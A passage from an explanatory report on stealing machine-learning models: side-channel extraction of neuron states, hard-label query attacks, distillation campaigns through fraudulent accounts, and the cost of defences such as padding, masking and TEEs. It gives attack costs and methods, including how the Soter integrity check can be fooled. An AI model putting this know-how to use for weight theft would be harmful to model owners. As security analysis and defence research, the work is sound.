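This replaces the search for bends, the sorting of bends by neuron, and the voting method for signs. A layer with 256 neurons has $2^{256}$ possible combinations of signs, but the comparisons reduce them to two without further queries. In the experiment, a single trace gave the right sign 99.7% of the time.

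The last layer has no ReLU, so the attacker trains it on the labels collected along the way.

### Pooling and unusual neurons

The measurements also work when bends in the boundary are hard to interpret. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, so a neuron can switch without affecting the label. Coqueret and colleagues trained a small network with such a layer and found that the bends no longer matched the points where neurons switched. An attacker who measures the neurons directly still detects every switch.

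As in a query-only attack, the attacker can ignore neurons that are always inactive and merge those that are always active into the next layer. Coqueret and colleagues also describe neurons with one input that is almost always zero. The attacker has few chances to measure the weight on that input, so recovering such a neuron can take ten times as many queries as recovering an ordinary one.

### Networks extracted

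Coqueret and colleagues report four complete extractions from labels:

| Network | Parameters | Queries | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 2 hidden layers | 2,059 | 142,000 | 99.5% |
| Fully connected, 4 hidden layers | 935,370 | 77 million | 97.2% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,721,802 | 67 million | 93.2% |
| Shortened MobileNetV1, a convolutional network | 5,234 | 397,000 | 88.4% |

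The network with 935,370 parameters has the same architecture as the one Carlini and colleagues attacked. Adversarial examples made using the copies of the last three networks fooled the originals about 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the method.

Most of the missing fidelity comes from the last layer, the only one the attacker has to train. When the researchers combined the recovered hidden layers of MobileNetV1 with the original last layer, fidelity rose from 88.4% to 99.6%. They suggest recovering the logits through a side channel to improve this layer, although the attacker would then need a practice device after all.

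Errors also grow with depth, because each layer's equations use the calculated outputs of the layers before it. In MobileNetV1 with 32-bit numbers, the largest error in a weight was about 0.000002 in the first layer and 0.05 in the last hidden layer.

### The cost of imperfect measurements

All four extractions assume that one trace always reveals a neuron's state correctly. In real measurements on 12 neurons, a single trace was correct 85.9% of the time. The attacker can raise this to 99.9% by collecting 13 traces of the same input and taking the majority result.

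Chen and colleagues' query-only attack took about 5.9 million queries on the network with 2,059 parameters, 41 times as many as the side-channel attack. If each query needs 13 traces, however, the side-channel attack has to run the model about 1.9 million times, and its advantage falls to a factor of three.

Even a success rate of 99.9% may be too low. Coqueret and colleagues calculate that, with 40 tests per critical point, only 96.1% of the points would be correct. A neuron in the first layer of this network has 1,024 inputs, so about 40 of its 1,024 equations would be wrong. If errors are independent, the attacker needs 31 traces per query for a 95% chance of getting all the equations right, which would nearly eliminate the saving. The attacker might need fewer traces with a better probe or a method that tolerates some wrong equations, both of which Coqueret and colleagues propose but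 leave to future work.

The larger networks are even further from a practical demonstration. At 13 traces per query, extracting the network with 935,370 parameters would require about a billion traces. Collecting them would take around 500 days at 2 million traces a day, the rate in the BarraCUDA experiment on a different device. The network with 1.7 million parameters needs 6.9 MB to store its 32-bit weights, but the test board has 2 MB of flash memory. The results therefore show what an attacker could do with perfect measurements, and only the measurement of neuron states has been demonstrated.

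### Query costs with and without leakage

| Leaked information | Access required | Effect on the number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Input size (Lee and colleagues) | A program on the same processor, plus the target's confidence scores | 30,000 queries sometimes beat 90,000 with the wrong size |
| Logits (Coqueret and colleagues, 2023) | The device, a probe and an identical device for practice | No figures for model extraction |
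| Neuron states (Coqueret and colleagues, 2024) | The device, a probe, the architecture and a free choice of inputs | 142,000 instead of 5.9 million on one small network, with perfect measurements |

The experiments on input size are the best controlled, because they keep the targets, query budgets and training methods the same. However, they lack a comparison with an attacker who tries several sizes. The recovered logits have no controlled comparison, because the researchers did not use them to copy a model.

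In the hard-label setting, the evidence on neuron states includes only one direct comparison of query counts, for the network with 2,059 parameters. Carlini and colleagues did not extract the last layer of the larger network, so there is no total to compare with the 77 million queries. For MobileNetV1, Coqueret and colleagues trained an ordinary substitute on the same queries and labels, and its fidelity was only 21.1%. However, those queries were random inputs, which suit the side-channel attack but are poor training data. Oliynyk and colleagues exceeded 90% with 45,000 real pictures, although against different networks.

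The researchers also simulated their attack on six small networks that return precise numerical scores. The side channel gave more accurate weights in every case. The attack needed fewer queries than the best query-only attack on four of the networks, by a factor of at most three, and more queries on the other two. An attacker who already receives precise scores can locate critical points without measuring the chip.

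Query-only attacks have improved since 2024, so the side channel now saves less work. Tang and colleagues' method recovers signs from labels more reliably than the earlier voting method. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the sorting of bends by several orders of magnitude and applies the approach to LeNet-5 (a small convolutional network) with max-pooling. Hard-label attacks are no longer confined to fully connected networks, as they were when Coqueret and colleagues made their comparison.

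The leak could still greatly reduce the number of queries. In their complete query-only attack, Ito and colleagues used 5.3 billion queries on a network with 13,546 parameters. The side-channel attack's query count is almost 70 times lower, for a network with almost 70 times as many parameters. Even if each query needed 13 traces, the total would be about five times lower. However, the two attacks used different networks and tested fidelity on different inputs, and the side-channel attack assumed perfect measurements.

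An attacker who holds the device also faces different limits on queries. A customer of an online service pays for each query, and the provider can limit or monitor their queries. Someone with a probe on their own microcontroller is limited in practice only by the time it takes to record the traces.

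## Who has the access, and what the defences cost

The threat from side channels depends heavily on where a model runs and who can get near the hardware. Anyone who buys a smart camera can put a probe on the chip inside it, but very few people could do the same to a graphics processor in a data centre.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, examines how someone might steal the weights of the most advanced language models. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies, and listed 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to seizing a building by military force. The list includes side channels, model extraction and distillation (training one model on another's answers). The report also defines five security levels. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal groups and disloyal employees, and level 5 the top-priority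 operations of the most capable states. RAND considered level 5 unachievable in 2024.

### Access to a model in a data centre

Customers have the easiest access because the provider sells it to them. They can send queries and time the answers. A network observer must be between a user and the service, as the operator of an office network or Wi-Fi hotspot already is.

Mohammadi and colleagues count shared clouds among the most prominent weak points of deep-learning hardware. A co-tenant attacker has to share a machine with the model, so the risk depends on the model's size. According to RAND, the weights of the most advanced models take up terabytes. Holding one terabyte in memory takes 13 graphics processors with 80 GB each, and a server usually has eight. A model that large occupies whole machines, leaving no space for other customers. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up only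 16 GB, so its owner may save money by renting part of a graphics processor while other customers use the rest.

The cloud company controls both the host software and the building. An AI company that rents ordinary servers has to trust the cloud company not to read the weights from memory, which would require no side channel. RAND recommends that companies defending against intelligence agencies keep their weights on separate machines in a room of their own, but suspects that standard cloud services can't offer this.

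Employees of the AI company may be a bigger worry. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted experts on protecting the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models. The experts gave the highest priority to threats involving people, such as bribery and careless conversation. The study cites a 2025 US indictment accusing a Chinese national of uploading technical information from a major technology company before leaving to start another.

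An employee with access to the weights doesn't need a side channel, but someone with access only to the building might. Maintenance and cleaning staff can often get close to servers, and RAND cites a collection of more than 20,000 US data breaches, almost 12% of which involved some physical element. It recommends routine searches for unauthorised devices from level 3 upwards.

Attacks that reveal only a model's architecture are also less valuable because insiders can disclose it. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because many engineers need to know it and any of them could remember it. A competitor may find it easier to hire such an engineer than to measure cache activity.

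### Large weights and small keys

Many experts think side channels are too slow for anyone to leak all the weights of a large model directly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also call this impractical. At six minutes per weight, the rate in the BarraCUDA attack, one graphics card would need nearly six million years to analyse a terabyte of 16-bit weights, which is 500 billion weights. Someone who can record unencrypted traffic between chips could work much faster, but encrypting the connection stops that.

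An encryption key is a much easier target than the weights because it is much smaller. A side channel that leaked one bit per minute would reveal a 256-bit key in just over four hours, while leaking a terabyte of weights would take 15 million years. An attacker who also had a copy of the encrypted weight file could decrypt it to obtain the exact model. RAND cites research in which equipment costing $3,000 extracted decryption keys from outside a room. Login credentials are similarly small and could give an attacker direct access to the weights.

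RAND's interviewees disagreed more about side channels than about ordinary hacking. The size argument also applies only to large models. A network with 550,000 16-bit weights takes up 1.1 MB, and simulations suggest that an attacker with good enough measurements could make a working copy of it.

### Access to a model on a device

Companies often have good reasons to run models outside their own data centres. Saini and colleagues mention businesses that won't send confidential data to an outside provider, cars and robots that must work without a connection, and phones with their own AI chips. In each case, the provider hands the model to someone who might want to copy it.

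The owner of a device can choose its inputs, measure it for months and buy an identical one to practise on. Mohammadi and colleagues add that small devices often have little protection against tampering and that physical attacks on them are hard to detect. The provider can't ban a suspicious customer who never connects to its servers. If the device stores the model's weights unencrypted, the owner can read them without a side channel.

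### The case for the query-only model

Every customer has the access that the query-only threat model assumes. An attack that works under this model therefore works against the service as sold, and the attacker doesn't need to get onto a particular machine. It also works for attackers with more access, provided they can still send queries, because they can ignore whatever else they observe. Lower bounds proved under this model may not hold for those attackers, as explained earlier.

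The assumption also lets researchers measure what the outputs alone reveal. A provider deciding whether to return probabilities needs to know how much they help an attacker, and an experiment that also used power measurements would mix the effects of the two. Providers learned from the attack on the last layer of OpenAI's models, for example, which interface features to change.

Query-only experiments are also cheap to repeat. The attack on two of those models cost $20. A side-channel experiment may be harder to repeat because it may depend on a particular chip, driver or probe position. The PAGE404 classifier, for example, was much less accurate on another cloud provider's machine.

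### The case against it

The assumption is false for a model on a device as soon as the customer has the device. It may also be false, without the owner knowing, for a small model on a shared machine.

Judging an attack by the number of queries it needs can also make a model look safer than it is. A customer would pay millions of dollars for the 5.3 billion queries in the complete hard-label attack, but someone who owns a device running the model pays nothing per query. If the device ran such a small network 10,000 times a second, the queries would take about six days, even without a side channel.

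The formal experiment also gives one attacker a fixed number of queries. A real attacker can open more accounts, so a limit on each account doesn't limit the attacker's total number of queries.

Despite these objections, the query-only threat model is a reasonable basis for deciding what a hosted service should return, especially when a large model runs on dedicated machines. But it offers weak support for claims that a model is hard to copy, unless the provider has separately ruled out the other kinds of access.

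### Distillation through official interfaces

AI companies' own accounts suggest that people do copy hosted models through ordinary queries. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company, which makes the Claude models, accuses three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets |
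|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

That is only about 700 exchanges per account. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, and says the laboratories got access through companies that resell it. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' queries with those of other customers.

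In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would provide training data for a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic used internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies to attribute the campaigns to the laboratories. It competes with the laboratories it accuses and uses the case to argue for export controls on chips. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports the accusations as Anthropic's. Mohammadi and colleagues mention an earlier suspicion that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's models, but say no definitive evidence has confirmed it.

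If Anthropic is right, the laboratories obtained training data for substitute models, not Claude's weights or a functionally equivalent copy. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the substitutes improved. The case also doesn't show that side-channel attacks are rare. Anthropic found the campaigns by studying its own traffic, which wouldn't reveal an attacker who measured a machine without sending queries.

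### The public record of side-channel theft

RAND says attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 methods it lists in the real world. Its side-channel examples include the CIA's use of microphones to spy on an Egyptian cipher machine and researchers' recovery of passwords from the sound of typing. For AI hardware, it cites demonstrations that information can leak between programs or graphics processors. Neither RAND nor the side-channel entry in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study gives an example of anyone stealing a commercial model through a side channel.

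This is weak evidence that such thefts haven't happened. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. Side-channel attacks can also leave little trace, particularly if the attacker owns the device.

Leading models have leaked in other ways. Citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

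### Why protecting the interface isn't enough

Providers can make query-only extraction harder by limiting queries, rounding scores or adding noise to them, and monitoring for suspicious use. RAND includes limits on queries at level 3 and noise at level 4, but considers such AI-specific measures less reliable than most of its other recommendations.

Query limits protect large models quite well against a single account. If a model can choose from 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most 16.6 bits, and an attacker receiving 100 tokens per second would need about 150 years to collect a terabyte. RAND's estimate for this rate is more cautious, at "months". With 20,000 accounts, however, the 150 years would fall to less than three days. These figures are theoretical minimums, and no published attack uses queries nearly so efficiently.

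None of these measures changes what the hardware does while it computes an answer:

- Query limits don't affect a network observer or a co-tenant who watches other people's queries, and the owner of a device may have no limit at all.
- Rounding and output noise come after the chip has calculated the full score, so they don't hinder someone who measures the calculation itself.
- Monitoring can detect strange queries, but an attacker may not need strange ones. In the simulated power attacks, ordinary photographs worked better than random noise.

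Closing the other channels requires changes to the traffic, the software or the hardware. Each defence helps against some attackers and leaves others unaffected:

| Defence | Attackers it hinders | Main cost | What still leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded or batched responses | Network observers | Bandwidth and delay | Length and duration, unless these are padded too |
| Secret-independent computation | Customers, co-tenants and host operators | Loss of time-saving shortcuts | Architecture, power and electromagnetic signals |
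| Dedicated hardware | Co-tenants | Idle capacity | Signals visible to operators, observers and device owners |
| Masking and shuffling | Device owners | Extra arithmetic | Architecture, and weights after more measurements |
| TEE | Host operators | Encryption and less choice of hardware | Memory-access patterns and physical signals |

### Padding, batching and delays

A service that streams its answers can pad every packet to the same length. If tokens average four characters and the service pads each one to 32, a 500-token answer grows eightfold, from 2,000 characters to 16,000, which is still less data than a small photograph. Padding hides the length of each token, but not how many there are or when they arrive.

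Batching sends several tokens together, so the answer arrives in visible jumps. A service that generates 50 tokens per second and sends them in groups of 20 sends text every 0.4 seconds. Batching protects conversations only partially. In the Whisper Leak experiment, timing still revealed a good deal about conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already sent its tokens in groups.

Hiding the total time adds more overhead. If 95% of answers take 2 seconds and 5% take 20, making them all take 20 raises the average wait from 2.9 seconds to 20. Rounding each time up to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds adds less delay. This at most doubles the wait for answers that take more than half a second, and an observer learns at most 2.6 bits from the total time.

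Random delays are less effective because an attacker can average them out. In the earlier example with a 2 ms gap between two architectures, the attacker needed about 1,540 timings. Delays spread evenly between 0 and 346 ms have a standard deviation of 100 ms and would raise that number to about 40,000. At Google's 2016 price, the extra timings would have cost the attacker less than $20, while every customer would wait 173 ms longer on average. Random delays help more against someone checking a prompt cache, where averaging is difficult.

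### Computation that doesn't depend on secrets

Programmers can write software so that its running time and memory accesses don't depend on secret values. RAND recommends that a model's running time not depend on its weights, but makes this recommendation only for security level 5. The running time of dense layers is already nearly independent of their weights.

The defences lose efficiency mainly by giving up shortcuts such as skipping inactive neurons. If a layer normally needs only a tenth of a set of weights, a version that hides which neurons are active has to read all of them, which is ten times as much data. Turning off speculative decoding could also slow responses considerably, judging by how much faster GPT-4 Turbo was on easy requests than on hard ones.

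Constant running time doesn't hide the architecture, because a larger network still takes longer. A provider could disguise a layer's size by adding dummy neurons. Making a layer with 300 inputs and 300 outputs look like one with 512 of each would take 2.9 times as many multiplications.

Power and electromagnetic measurements also remain a problem. The attack that detected when neurons switched worked on a constant-time ReLU function.

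### Dedicated hardware

Giving a model its own machine keeps out co-tenants. This adds little cost for a very large model, which fills whole machines anyway. A small model that uses 30% of a machine's capacity would cost about 3.3 times as much to run if its owner had to pay for the whole machine.

Even when a service runs on dedicated hardware, its customers share the model's software. If they share a prompt cache, prompts can leak between them, so each customer needs a separate cache. The service then has to repeat computation whenever two customers send prompts with the same beginning.

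### Masking and shuffling

Engineers who protect cryptographic devices from power analysis often use masking, which splits each secret into random parts. Suppose a weight is 37 and the chip works with numbers from 0 to 255, starting again at 0 after 255. The chip generates a random number, say 200, and stores 93 as the other part, because 93 + 200 = 293, which wraps around to 37. To multiply the weight by 3, the chip multiplies each part separately and gets 23 and 88 after wrapping. These add up to 111, which is 3 × 37.

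Two-part masking uses new random numbers on each run to split a weight into two parts, so the chip never handles the weight itself and neither part alone reveals anything about it. An attacker can combine measurements of both parts, but noise then becomes a much bigger obstacle. As a rule of thumb, doubling the noise means an attack needs four times as many traces on an unmasked chip and 16 times as many on one with two-part masking.

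Masking at least doubles the number of multiplications. Activation functions add more overhead, because the chip can't apply them separately to each part of a split value. For example, −3 can be split into 2 and −5. ReLU turns −3 into 0, but applying it to the parts gives 2 and 0, which add up to 2. The chip needs a special procedure to get the right result without putting the secret back together. Masking suits integers better than floating-point numbers, which don't wrap around when they overflow.

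Shuffling performs the operations in random order. If a multiplication can happen at any of 16 moments, its correlation with the signal at one moment falls to a sixteenth, and the attacker needs about 256 times as many traces. The CSI NN attack would need about 51,000 traces per weight instead of 200. But the attacker can add up the signals from all 16 moments and reduce the number to about 3,200. Shuffling adds relatively little overhead on a chip that performs one operation at a time, but it is harder to combine with the fixed parallel routines of a graphics processor.

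Neural networks are also much larger than the secrets these methods were designed to protect. A cipher key may be 16 bytes long, while a network has millions or billions of weights. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that leakage can vary from layer to layer, so engineers can't test one layer and assume the others are equally safe.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the weights from the operator of the machine, but only if the software inside uses it properly. RAND says the TEE should generate the encryption key for the weights itself and never release it. It should run only code that the model's owner has approved and that returns answers but never weights.

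A confidential GPU extends this protection to the graphics processor, but it has to encrypt data on its way in and out. If the whole model fits on the chip, the weights are transferred only once, and each query adds a few kilobytes of text, so the overhead should be modest. It may be higher for a model spread over several chips, which have to exchange data for every token.

RAND noted in 2024 that confidential graphics processors might not yet be ready for general use and did not protect against physical attacks. It still recommended them from security level 4 because the experts agreed so strongly on their importance. A trusted execution environment (TEE) also doesn't automatically hide which memory pages a program uses, as SparSEEty showed on the main processor. A TEE has no effect on query-only extraction, since customers still receive the model's answers.

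### A protocol that fails without a side channel

Some companies can't run their whole model in a TEE, because suitable hardware is scarce or too slow. Computing directly on encrypted data would avoid the need for a TEE, but Saini and colleagues consider this too slow for language models. Many systems therefore divide the work between a TEE and an ordinary graphics processor.

Early versions of this approach ran only the most sensitive layers in the TEE and left the others exposed. Later systems protect the weights by scrambling them. Saini and colleagues were able to break one of these systems, TransLinkGuard, because it reused the same few lists of noise for every query. Constant-time code, better shielding or hidden memory accesses would not stop the attack, because the attacker uses only data that the protocol sends to the graphics processor.

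The same flaw undermines a method of checking the graphics processor's work. In systems such as Soter and TSQP, the TEE mixes test inputs with users' data and checks the results against answers it already knows. Soter makes all its tests from ten fixed inputs:

$$m' = \sum_{i=1}^{10}\alpha_i m_i.$$

The coefficients $\alpha_i$ change, but every test lies in the same ten-dimensional space. The attacker can find this space by comparing many batches, and then recognise the tests. Answering the tests correctly and falsifying the other results defeats the check, although it doesn't copy the model.

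Using new noise for every token would fix the confidentiality problem but add considerable overhead. LLaMA-3 8B has 32 layers, and the protected multiplication in each one uses a matrix of 14,336 by 4,096 weights. To calculate the effect of the new noise, the TEE would have to read all 32 matrices for every token, which is about 3.8 GB at two bytes per weight.

The provider could instead prepare lists of noise in advance and use each only once. For each token, every layer would need 14,336 random numbers and 4,096 results, or about 1.2 MB across all layers. A 1,000-token answer would use up 1.2 GB of stored noise, and the provider would have to keep supplying more.
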